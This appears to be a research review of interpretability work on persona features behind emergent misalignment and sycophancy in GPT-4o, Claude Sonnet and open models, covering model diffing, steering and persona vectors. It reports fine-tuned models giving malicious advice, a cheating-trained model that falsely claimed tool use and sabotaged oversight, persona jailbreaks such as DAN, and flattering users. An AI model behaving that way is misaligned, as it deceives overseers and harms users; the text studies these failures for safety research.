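The activations of feature #−1 also suggest a link to the assistant persona. On web documents, it activates on explanatory text that reminded Dupré la Tour of ChatGPT's usual tone. In chats, it is strongest on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's message, where no other feature is as active. It is also slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt, on "you" in the user's message and on many tokens of the reply. When the model answered the same questions once as the assistant and once as a user, #−1 ranked ninth among the features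 that were more active in the assistant's answers. OpenAI points to "seemingly related observations" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025).

Although both are called "assistant" features, Sonnet's responds to people speaking in turn and GPT-4o's to a style of explanation. Setting Sonnet's feature to a negative value made the model claim to be a person. Dupré la Tour steered GPT-4o against feature #−1 and used GPT-5 to compare the answers, which it described as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" after steering. A persona includes an identity, a manner and a set of habits, and each feature may capture a different part of it.

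### Protection without a threat

Steering against these features in the original GPT-4o had much less effect than restoring them in the misaligned models, and many of the best re-aligning features had only a limited ability to misalign the original model. Strengthening the malicious-character features caused misalignment, and weakening them reduced it. Dupré la Tour concludes that the malicious features drive misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it.

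The assistant features work like a brake, which stops a car that is rolling downhill, but releasing it on level ground doesn't make the car move. Nothing in the original model pushes it towards malice, so the assistant features have nothing to hold back.

A toy calculation also shows why several features can each restore good behaviour. Suppose a reply turns malicious when the total contribution from malicious features exceeds the total counteracting contribution from assistant features, and no feature's contribution can be negative.

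| Model | Change | Malicious push | Protection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Good |
| Original | One assistant feature removed | 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | Good |
| Original | Malicious feature raised by 4 | 4 | 3 | Malicious |
| Misaligned | None | 2 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | Malicious |
| Misaligned | Any one assistant feature raised by 2 | 2 | 3 | Good |
| Misaligned | Malicious feature removed | 0 | 1 | Good |

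Any one of the three assistant features can provide the missing protection, but removing one from the original model leaves the other two in place. Even removing all three would not push the model towards malice.

The calculation reproduces the pattern but doesn't prove that GPT-4o works this way. Weakening #−1 in the original model and then gradually strengthening a malicious feature could test the idea. If #−1 is protective, misalignment should appear at a lower strength than usual. The post reports no such experiment.

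A simpler explanation for the weak effect of removal is that a model can stop being an assistant without becoming malicious. The whimsical answers from steering against #−1 fit this explanation, as does a result in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). Steering models away from the assistant along a contrastive direction made them adopt other roles more fully, and stronger steering made them mystical or theatrical. Whimsical or mystical replies would not raise a score that counts malicious ones.

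### The same test in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the restoring experiment on open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and another on sound answers about the same subject. Comparing the two copies removes changes caused by the subject alone. Training on the harmful answers weakened features for refusals, responses to crises, empathetic language and the assistant's identity.

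Restoring a single weakened feature often undid most of the damage. In Llama-3.1-8B after medical training, strengthening a feature labelled "Assistant role-claims" reduced the rate of misaligned replies from 22.92% to 1.67%. The test used eight questions with 30 replies each, so misaligned replies fell from 55 to 4. A feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced the rate in Gemma 2 9B from 27.50% to 1.25%, and one for safety warnings reduced it in Qwen2.5-7B from 20.74% to 2.50%. (An appendix gives Qwen's starting rate as 25.42%.) The effects mostly carried over to the other subjects, although the models trained on insecure answers were harder to repair.

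Only the Llama feature clearly concerns being an assistant, so these results are better evidence for a protective effect than for a single assistant persona. Vetter and colleagues also chose their candidates partly by reading labels, giving priority to refusals, safety guidance and empathy, so the kinds of feature they found partly reflect those priorities. Unlike #−1, the restored features did not reduce incoherence.

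The group also tested whether random features could make well-behaved models misaligned, and they almost never did. It did not test whether random features could repair a misaligned model. This matters because if the misaligned state is fragile, many strong interventions might disrupt it, and a successful repair would be weaker evidence about the assistant persona.

### Does a stronger assistant flatter more?

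There are some reasons to expect feature #−1 to increase sycophancy. Post-training builds the assistant persona and also makes models more sycophantic. The feature is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so it might work like the chat-template features of Sun and colleagues, which generally increased sycophancy in tuned models.

Even if the assistant persona and sycophancy both come from post-training, that doesn't show that they share a cause within the model. Post-training also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't mean that a refusal feature must produce compliments. The persona and sycophancy could lie along different directions, as praise and agreement seem to in several models.

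The post on GPT-4o offers only one clue about tone. GPT-5 described the answers with #−1 strengthened as "clear, neutral, practical advice". This sounds willing but not especially warm, which is some evidence against a rise in flattery. The answers could still be deferential, because clear and practical advice can rest on a user's mistake. For example, the Moon landing speech could be plain and competent but repeat the user's wrong date of 1968. The misalignment score doesn't help detect flattery either, since a model could call every business plan excellent without sounding malicious.

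OpenAI could settle the matter by strengthening #−1 in the original GPT-4o, giving it weak essays and questions with false premises, and separately counting completed tasks, undeserved compliments and uncorrected errors. A single score could mislead here too. On the scale that Yang's group uses, 0 means the model actively puts truth first, 50 is neutral and 100 is maximal sycophancy, so a feature that made all replies more neutral could lower a flattering model's score and raise a frank model's score.

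The closest measured test of whether the assistant persona is the source of sycophancy uses contrastive directions. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with directions for roles such as Skeptic and Peacekeeper. Each direction contrasts the model in a role with the model as the default assistant, so adding it moves the model towards the role and away from the assistant, and subtracting it does the reverse. If the assistant persona were the source of sycophancy, moving away from it should reduce sycophancy whichever role the model moves towards.

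The researchers tested how steering towards different personas affected agreement, using 300 philosophical questions in which the user first stated an opinion. Without steering, Gemma chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. Steering towards the Skeptic, the Judge or the Devil's Advocate reduced agreement in both models, and the Skeptic lowered Gemma's rate by 9.6 percentage points. Steering Gemma towards the Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator also moved it away from the assistant persona but made little difference to agreement, so the choice of new persona mattered more than the move away from the assistant.

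Two results in Qwen count against the idea that the assistant persona is the source of sycophancy. Steering away from the Scientist or the Contrarian, and so towards the default assistant, significantly reduced agreement. In Gemma, steering towards the same two roles reduced agreement. The Qwen results should be treated with some caution, because steering in random directions also made the model less sycophantic on average.

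The study also gives some reason to treat tone and deference as separate in the default persona. Unsteered Qwen usually sided with the user on philosophy, but in a small additional test graded by an AI reviewer, it gave the correct fact for all 16 factual claims, some true and some false. When a user wrote as the philosopher John Locke, unsteered Gemma told him it was "an honor to converse with such an influential mind". When steered towards the Skeptic, Gemma dropped the compliment and respectfully disagreed, but its recorded multiple-choice answer to the same question did not change.

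A persona's agreeableness may affect sycophancy more than whether the persona is an assistant. Kelkar and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues (2026), who found that models tended to be more sycophantic when they played more agreeable personas, with correlations of up to 0.87. If agreeableness does matter more, strengthening an assistant feature would increase flattery only to the extent that the developer had trained the assistant to be ingratiating, and the effect could differ between GPT-4o and Sonnet.

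Vetter's comparison gives another reason not to link extravagant praise too closely to the assistant. In three models, features for such praise grew stronger after harmful training, while those for the assistant's identity grew weaker. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise was among the five that rose most after harmful training in all three subjects. Features for exaggerated sarcastic praise in Qwen and propagandistic praise in Llama also rose. However, the group did not measure sycophancy, and mockery and propaganda are different from flattering a user.

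## Misaligned persona features and emergent misalignment

Harmful training weakens a model's assistant features and strengthens others, some of which can make GPT-4o malicious without further training. OpenAI researchers found this while following up on Betley and colleagues' discovery of emergent misalignment in early 2025. Betley's group had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and the model then recommended enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

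*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) traces emergent misalignment to characters the model learned in pretraining, such as villains and sarcastic advisers. The paper gives good evidence that features for such characters help cause the model's malicious replies. It is less certain that fine-tuning selects a whole character, or that a flattering character would behave like a malicious one.

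### Training on bad advice

The OpenAI group first checked that the effect was not limited to code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and give each a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one example, a user asks about nosebleeds after visits to the sauna. The correct answer is to use saline spray and see a doctor, the obviously wrong one is to spend more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one is to take a daily aspirin to thin the blood.

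The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these answers and then asked them 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted the replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on wrong answers about mathematics, science, health or cars had misalignment scores between 56% and 71%, compared with about 20% after training on insecure code and 0% for the original GPT-4o. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment.

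The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the researchers inferred that broad malice must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In a small share of cases, the model's written reasoning mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or DAN. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a character that users describe in jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions.

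### From two million features to ten

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the group used model diffing with the same SAE that revealed the assistant features. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the 44 prompts through both models, average each feature's activation over the tokens, and subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Rank the features by their increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000. Feature #1 rose most, #2 next, and so on.
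3. Add each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations at 0.4 times their typical length, and keep the 40 features that cause the most misalignment.
4. Try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 for each of the 40, and use the highest one that leaves no more than 10% of replies incoherent.
5. Subtract the same directions in the misaligned models, and check whether their replies improve.
6. Read the texts that activate the surviving features most strongly.

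The table lists the ten features that controlled misalignment best. The last column gives the original GPT-4o's misalignment score with the feature strengthened.

| Feature | Label | Texts that activate it most | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Speech by morally questionable characters | 57% |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice | 43% |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | 38% |
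| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 23% |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense | 15% |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction | 9% |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narrative prose of many kinds | 8% |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down serious events | 7% |
| #269 | Scathing review | Hostile reviews of entertainment | 6% |
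| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | 6% |

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, includes three passages that strongly activate the toxic persona feature. In one, a German pilot and a corporal laugh about wartime attacks, including one on a crowd at a market. In another, a character in a Harry Potter story plots to trap Harry into marriage. In the third, a man boasts of a system for seducing any woman he meets. When the researchers strengthened the feature in GPT-4o, the model answered in the style of a comically evil character.

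In chats, the feature is most active on jailbreaks, especially those that give the model a new personality. When the researchers used its peak activation to detect these persona jailbreaks, it distinguished them from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from jailbreaks that used some other trick, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research, with an AUC of 0.93. The second result is the best reason to call it a persona feature, because both kinds of jailbreak seek forbidden material but only persona jailbreaks describe a character. However, those descriptions also contain a lot of transgressive language, so the feature could partly represent a way of talking.

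Sarcasm features can make a model malicious. Sarcastic advice recommends the opposite of what the writer believes, so a user who takes it literally gets harmful advice. The sarcasm features are related but distinct, with cosine similarities of up to 0.34, and the toxic persona feature has a similarity of only 0.02 with the feature for sarcasm in fiction. Several different features can therefore lead GPT-4o to behave badly.

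### How much the toxic persona feature explains

Strengthening feature #10 gave the original GPT-4o a misalignment score of 57%, about as high as training on bad advice did. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. It removed almost all of it from the model trained on insecure code, but left much of it in the model trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI describes steering as a blunt instrument because, at the strengths needed to cause misalignment, the replies were sometimes incoherent or stopped abruptly.

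Models with similar overall scores can behave differently. Wang and colleagues also gave the models a broader test of 179 prompts, which separately measures behaviours such as illegal recommendations, factual errors and attempts to avoid oversight. With feature #10 strengthened, GPT-4o made illegal recommendations 54% of the time but scored 0% for factual errors. Eight models trained on bad advice scored between 61% and 92% for factual errors. Feature #10 therefore reproduces much of the malicious behaviour but not the factual errors, which those models learned directly from their training. None of the ten features alone reproduced the full pattern of any misaligned model.

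The type of error in the training data also affected which features became active. Obvious errors tended to activate the sarcasm features, and models trained on them gave more absurd or satirical answers. Subtle errors tended to activate the understatement feature, which makes sense for answers like the training example that blames flickering dashboard lights on condensation and tells the driver not to worry.

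### Early warning and repair

The increase in feature #10's activation separated every misaligned model from every well-behaved one in the main comparison. For the strongest features, average activations on a single test prompt could classify a model accurately. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers had picked the features by studying several of the same models. However, #10 was also a useful warning sign in two harder cases.

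In one experiment, researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers in varying proportions in the training data. Misalignment became noticeable when 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. Feature #10 rose substantially with only 5% bad data in either subject, while the misalignment score was still 0%. A developer monitoring the feature could have caught the problem before it showed up on the standard test.

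The other case was a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating at programming tasks. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet #10 was more active in it than in a version trained on honest solutions. Other tests then showed that the cheating model was more deceptive. It claimed to have used unavailable tools 18% of the time and sabotaged oversight in 46% of the scenarios, compared with 7% and 23% for the honest version.

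Repairing a misaligned model took little data. The model trained on insecure code had a misalignment score of 17.7%. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the score to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous reply. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, so the repair data did not have to be on the same subject as the data that caused the misalignment.

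However, even when a model scored well on the main test, some bad behaviours had not fully disappeared on the broader tests after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed above the original level.

### The case for a character learned in pretraining

OpenAI suggests thinking about fine-tuning by asking what sort of person would do well at the training task, and how that person would behave elsewhere. Applied to bad advice, the argument runs as follows:

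1. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious and sarcastic ones.
2. Bad advice is more likely to come from these characters than from a helpful assistant.
3. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the training answers more likely, so it strengthens the features for these characters.
4. The characters do other bad things besides giving bad advice, and strengthening their features brings out those behaviours too.
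5. The malicious replies of the fine-tuned model depend on these features.

An SAE trained on the base model contains the persona features, which directly supports the premise that they form during pretraining. But this method could hardly have found evidence against that premise, because such an SAE has no feature for something that first appears during fine-tuning. A character formed during fine-tuning would be missed or would show up as a mixture of old features.

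Wang and colleagues strengthened feature #10 in the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Its loss fell on all the sets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the sets of correct advice. Strengthening #10 can therefore reduce the loss during fine-tuning on bad advice, even if nothing else in the model changes. This doesn't show that strengthening #10 reduces the loss more than any other change would, or that fine-tuning starts there.

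The steering experiments support the last two premises, but #10 does not reproduce the factual errors, and subtracting it leaves some models partly misaligned. The weakened assistant features may explain part of the remaining misalignment.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) discusses further evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat for rewards in training. When the researchers used additional documents to break the association between such cheating and bad behaviour, the broader misalignment disappeared. What a model has learned about the meaning of an act seems to affect what else it does after training on that act, as the persona explanation predicts. The result would also fit a looser account in which concepts are associated but don't belong to any particular character.

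Some rival explanations don't involve a persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions evidence that broad misalignment is easier to learn than misbehaviour confined to one subject. This is compatible with the persona explanation, because an evil persona already in the model could make the broad solution easier to learn. The paper also cites a result that fits the persona explanation less well. The distance of a prompt from the training data, measured inside the model before fine-tuning, predicted how harmful the reply would be after fine-tuning. Models told to play an evil persona showed a different relationship between distance and harm. If fine-tuning switched the model to an evil persona on every prompt, the two patterns should have matched.

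A geometric explanation is that feature directions overlap, so strengthening a feature for bad advice might also strengthen toxic features, much as activating one feature in the pentagon affects the readings for its neighbours. Vetter and colleagues cite a finding by Minegishi and colleagues that training data was more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features lay close to toxic ones. The loss experiment is some evidence against a pure side effect, since strengthening #10 itself makes the bad advice more likely. But it can't rule out a pure side effect, because moving the activations along #10 also moves them along any overlapping direction.

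*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that explanations of this kind depend on subjectively defined changes to a model's internals and on particular training sets. It looks instead at how similar the base model's representations of the training data are. The objection about training sets is less persuasive now that the effect has appeared with nine datasets in GPT-4o and with other datasets in several open models. The objection about subjectivity is stronger, because researchers are making an interpretation when they describe a feature that activates strongly on villains' speech as a simulated villain.

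Good evidence supports a modest version of the persona explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens several features that were already associated with bad characters in the model, by amounts that vary with context. The evidence doesn't establish that fine-tuning replaces one complete character with another.

### Choosing features by attribution

The ten features also depend on how the researchers searched. They steered only with the 1,000 features that had risen most, so they would not have tested a feature that rose slightly but had a large effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to correct this by ranking features by their estimated effect on the reply. Unlike model diffing, which compares two versions of a model, their method needs only one.

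The method is attribution, which Templeton's group used on Sonnet, applied here to whole replies instead of a choice between two tokens. The researchers start with a prompt to which the misaligned model sometimes replies well and sometimes badly. For a given reply, the loss $L$ is low if the model considers the reply likely, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ at prompt token $t$. The attribution of feature $i$ estimates how much $L$ would rise if the token had only an average amount of the feature's direction:

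$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the activation at the token, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually strong on the prompt and makes the reply more likely. The researchers average the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for the good reply from the score for the bad one, and average over many pairs.

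Suppose one feature is 5 units above its average, but moving along its direction doesn't change the loss. Its attribution is $0 \times 5 = 0$. Another feature is 0.5 units above its average, but each unit lowers the loss on the bad reply by 2, so its attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Ranking by activation would put the irrelevant feature first. Attribution is only an approximation, so the researchers confirmed the results by steering.

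They applied the method to a model trained on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of good and bad replies. The top 100 features by attribution included more features that could increase or reduce misalignment than the top 100 by activation change, and their average effect was larger. Vetter and colleagues found the same problem with activation rankings in open models, where the increase in a feature's activation did not correlate with its effect when they steered with it.

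The feature ranked highest by attribution, which the researchers called "provocative", also had the largest steering effect, raising misalignment by 53 percentage points. Long, emotionally charged political arguments activate it most, and the words most closely aligned with its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". When the feature was strengthened, the model wrote aggressive replies, often with violent or extreme rhetoric.

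The provocative feature (#10) seems different from the toxic persona feature, which responds to speech by bad characters and is aligned with words such as "killing" and "executions". However, Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't compare the two or say where the provocative feature falls in their ranking. They also list a #10, associated with the word "pathetic", but that number is a rank by attribution and is unrelated to the earlier numbering. The cosine similarity of the provocative and toxic persona directions would show how much they overlap. If they are distinct, the toxic persona is one of several strong influences, and at least one of the others seems to be a heated style of argument rather than a character.

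### The web pages behind the features

Vetter and colleagues looked for misaligned persona features in four open models and for the kind of text they might come from. They again chose candidates partly by label from the features that rose most after harmful training, this time favouring labels about jailbreaks, manipulation, toxicity and mockery. About 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when strengthened in well-behaved models. The table shows the strongest of these in each model, next to the highest misalignment rate that fine-tuning produced.

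| Model | Strongest feature | Rate with steering | Highest rate with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.00% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.58% | 22.92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.25% | 24.58% |

(The fine-tuning figures are from the paper's summary. Its detailed results give higher rates for Llama and Qwen, about 27% each.)

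Gemma 3's feature closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. It activates on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, and strengthening it made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans. The other models' features are more varied. On one prompt, three Gemma 2 features produced a would-be god demanding worship, a lecture on the proper roles of men and women, and a call to mass action. A common theme was pursuing power and treating ethical limits as obstacles.

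The developers of these models do not publish their pretraining data, so the group substituted one million web pages from an open collection, divided equally among 24 topics. They ranked the pages by each feature's average activation and read the top pages for 23 features. Many of these pages described villains, often on fan sites for films and games. Others dealt with coercion and abuse, and the sarcasm features responded to mocking posts on many subjects.

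The pages about abuse included first-person accounts of it, and someone describing a partner's manipulation is not playing a manipulator, so "persona" is a doubtful label for some of the features. Strengthening Llama's feature for language about abusive control still raised the misalignment rate to 20.83%, so a feature for a harmful subject can apparently affect the model in much the same way as one for a harmful speaker.

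If models learn these characters from web text, training on the right web pages might bring the characters out. To test this, the group fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 pages that most activated one of its features. The targeted feature grew stronger in 21 of 23 cases, but the models tended to write like web pages instead of answering questions. For three features, the researchers then added a suitable question to each page and had GPT-4o-mini clean up the text without changing its content or tone. In a separate version, GPT-4o-mini used each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They also created new questions and answers from random pages. These are the results for 1,000 examples at the same learning rate:

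| Training text | Gemma 2 misaligned | Gemma 2 incoherent | Gemma 3 misaligned | Gemma 3 incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up human text | 2.29% | 73.33% | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| New answers from the same pages | 6.25% | 16.25% | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| New answers from random pages | 3.75% | 9.17% | 3.96% | 8.75% |

The human text mostly made the models incoherent. The new answers caused some coherent misalignment, though much less than harmful advice did. Answers based on the selected pages caused more misalignment than those based on random pages. Over four such comparisons, the odds of a misaligned reply were about 2.3 times as high with the selected pages. The evidence for this figure is limited because the test had only eight questions and the group trained each model only once.

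Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had also failed to produce ordinary emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, including vulnerable code and wrong answers to mathematics questions. Malicious replies appeared only together with incoherent ones, and harmless human datasets had nearly the same effect. Below the group's limit for incoherence, misalignment was under 1%. Feature #10 was not very active in these models, so something other than the toxic persona was probably responsible for the malicious replies.

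These failures narrow the persona explanation but don't refute it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant role instead of creating one. A description of a villain teaches the model about someone else, while an answer full of harmful advice shows the assistant behaving badly. Synthetic answers may also work better because they resemble what the model would write. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a model on harmful replies that people wrote in the role of an assistant. If those replies caused coherent misalignment, the role would matter more than the machine-written style.

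### Would a flattering character be malicious too?

The persona explanation doesn't clearly predict how training on flattering replies would change a model, because different characters flatter for different reasons. A con artist praises a victim to steal from him, and a nervous employee praises a manager to avoid an argument. The training might make a model dishonest in other ways if it strengthened features for the con artist, but merely timid if it strengthened features for the employee.

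Neither Wang and colleagues nor Vetter and colleagues tested their misaligned models for sycophancy, and the misalignment score would not detect a rise in flattery. Some of the bad advice in OpenAI's training data tells people what they would like to hear. One answer tells a driver not to worry about flickering dashboard lights, and another tells the person with nosebleeds not to bother with a doctor. Other answers raise false alarms, such as one claiming that people who take ancestry tests give up all their privacy rights.

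The most suggestive results from the open models concern features for praise. Vetter and colleagues strengthened them in well-behaved models and weakened them in models trained on harmful medical answers:

| Model | Feature | Misalignment when strengthened | Misalignment when weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.58% | 22.92% → 2.92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sarcastic praise | 10.42% | 27.50% → 13.75% |
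| Qwen 2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10.42% | 25.42% → 4.17% |

These features clearly affect misalignment, but mockery and propaganda are poor proxies for flattering a user. The Llama feature also activates on grandiose titles and self-glorification. Sonnet's sycophantic praise feature is likewise strongest on tributes to emperors and tsars, so it would be worth checking whether it makes the model malicious on prompts with nothing to praise. In the one reply that Templeton's group printed, the model was absurdly flattering but not hostile.

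Another case study by Dupre la Tour and Mossing, of a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, comes closest to testing sycophancy. They compared 148 pairs of appropriate and inappropriate replies. The feature with the highest attribution was the same provocative feature they had found in the model trained on bad health information. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased undesirable validation by 40 percentage points, more than strengthening any other feature they tested.

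This is evidence of a link between malice and one form of sycophancy, which surprised the researchers. It doesn't point to a flattering character, though, because the feature makes replies extreme, and an extreme reply might endorse a user's belief far too strongly for the same reason that it endorses violence. Undesirable validation is also closer to sycophantic agreement than to praise, and agreement and praise have separate directions in several models. Researchers could test the link by strengthening the feature while a user makes a mundane factual mistake, such as giving the wrong capital of Australia. If the model still agreed, a tendency toward extreme replies would be an unlikely explanation.

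Training models to be sycophantic has so far done little to make them malicious. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several open models on sycophantic answers from a public dataset. The models' misalignment scores rose by less than 5 percentage points on tests of truthfulness, harmful requests, deception and open-ended questions. By contrast, GPT-4o became malicious after training on bad advice.

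The study does not show which character the models learned, because the researchers did not measure how persona features changed. Agreeing with a user's opinion is also a milder fault than recommending aspirin for nosebleeds, and might not suggest a bad character. Researchers could use model diffing to investigate this. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on undeserved praise and another on false agreement, then check whether either kind of training strengthens the toxic persona feature, the sarcasm features or a separate feature for an eager subordinate.

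*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models became more sycophantic after preference training on apparently neutral data, and compares this with emergent misalignment. Both are unintended effects of narrow training, but they may not share a mechanism. A persona explanation would require evidence that the neutral data strengthened features for an agreeable character and that weakening those features reduced the sycophancy.

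## Persona vectors and other contrastive directions for sycophancy

Researchers can measure or reduce sycophancy without an SAE by building a contrastive direction from sycophantic and honest replies. Such directions have reduced agreement with users in several open models. However, they tend to affect other behavior too, and directions made for other purposes can reduce agreement about as much.

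### Paired answers in Llama 2

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed CAA, an early and influential version of the method, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They tested it for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. The sycophancy data came from multiple-choice questions in which users describe themselves and ask which of two statements the model agrees with. In one, a Sikh named Harjit asks whether the model agrees that Sikh teachings are essential for spiritual fulfilment or that they are one path among several.

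The researchers wrote out each of 1,000 questions twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that suits the user and once with the other letter. They recorded the residual stream at the letter and averaged the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D} \left[x(q, \text{sycophantic letter}) - x(q, \text{other letter})\right]$$

Because the two texts are identical up to their last token, the topic, length and wording cancel. If the sycophantic answer is A as often as it is B, the difference between the letters cancels too. The remaining difference is useful only if the model already represents what choosing A implies when it has just read "A". Some evidence suggests that it does. Llama 2 usually went on to justify whichever answer it had been given, and activations for the two kinds of answer began to separate about a third of the way through the layers.

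To steer the model, the group added a multiple of $v$ at every token after the user's prompt. They chose the layer by trying all of them and keeping the one with the largest effect, which was layer 13 in the smaller model and usually 14 or 15 in the larger one. These are the results for the sycophancy vector:

| Test | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, probability of the sycophantic option | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
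| 13B, probability of the sycophantic option | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 7B, sycophancy of free replies (0 to 10) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| 13B, probability of the right answer on MMLU | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 13B, probability of the right answer on TruthfulQA | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

On the multiple-choice questions, adding the sycophancy vector made the sycophantic option less likely in both models, the opposite of the intended effect. The group's claim that CAA consistently steered every behaviour fits the other behaviours better. For example, adding the hallucination vector raised the 13B model's score from 0.54 to 0.78.

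The vector did work as intended on open-ended replies. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the 7B model called it "a great idea" with twice the vector added, and recommended a balanced diet with twice the vector subtracted. But GPT-4's average ratings of the replies were all near the bottom of the scale, so there was little sycophancy to remove.

Panickssery and colleagues concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That seems to understate the effect of this vector. Subtracting it lowered the model's score from 0.63 to 0.58 on a two-option version of the test, where guessing would score 0.50. The model's score on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, improved slightly.

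In the comments on *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, the post that announced the work, a reader objected that ordinary fine-tuning removed the sycophancy and that steering added nothing. The published results support this for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning the 7B model on the non-sycophantic answers lowered its score from 0.69 to 0.29, and subtracting the vector as well left it at 0.33. On free replies, however, fine-tuning left the score at 0.58, while adding steering lowered it to 0.42. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model only how to answer multiple-choice questions. This is a fair point in favour of steering, but a change of 0.16 on a ten-point scale over 50 prompts is small.

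### From a description to a persona vector

A model that picks the letter A has not written a flattering sentence. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and built them from whole replies. Their pipeline needs only a description of the trait, and works as follows:

1. From the description, prepare system prompts that encourage the trait, others that discourage it, a set of questions likely to bring it out, and instructions for a judge. The setup described by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, has five prompts of each kind, 20 questions for building the vector and 20 for testing it.
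2. Have the model answer the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Have a judge model score how strongly each answer shows the trait, and discard answers that did not follow their prompt.
4. Average the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining answer, and subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. This gives one vector per layer.
5. Choose the layer to steer. For sycophancy, this was layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B.

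*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes the same kind of pipeline for altruism and gives the exact filter. The judge scores answers from 0 to 100, and the pipeline keeps a pair only if the positive answer scores at least 50 and the negative one scores below 50. If three pairs score (85, 10), (40, 5) and (70, 65), it keeps only the first. In the second pair, the model did not follow the instruction to show the trait, and in the third, it showed the trait when it should not have.

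The filter checks that the answers differ in the trait, but not that they are alike in length, warmth and emphasis. The answers also differ in what the model was told to do. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which used the pipeline for sycophancy, the positive prompt encourages the trait, while the negative one only instructs the model to be helpful. The sycophantic answers therefore come from a model following an instruction to flatter, which may be in a somewhat different state from a model that flatters without being told to.

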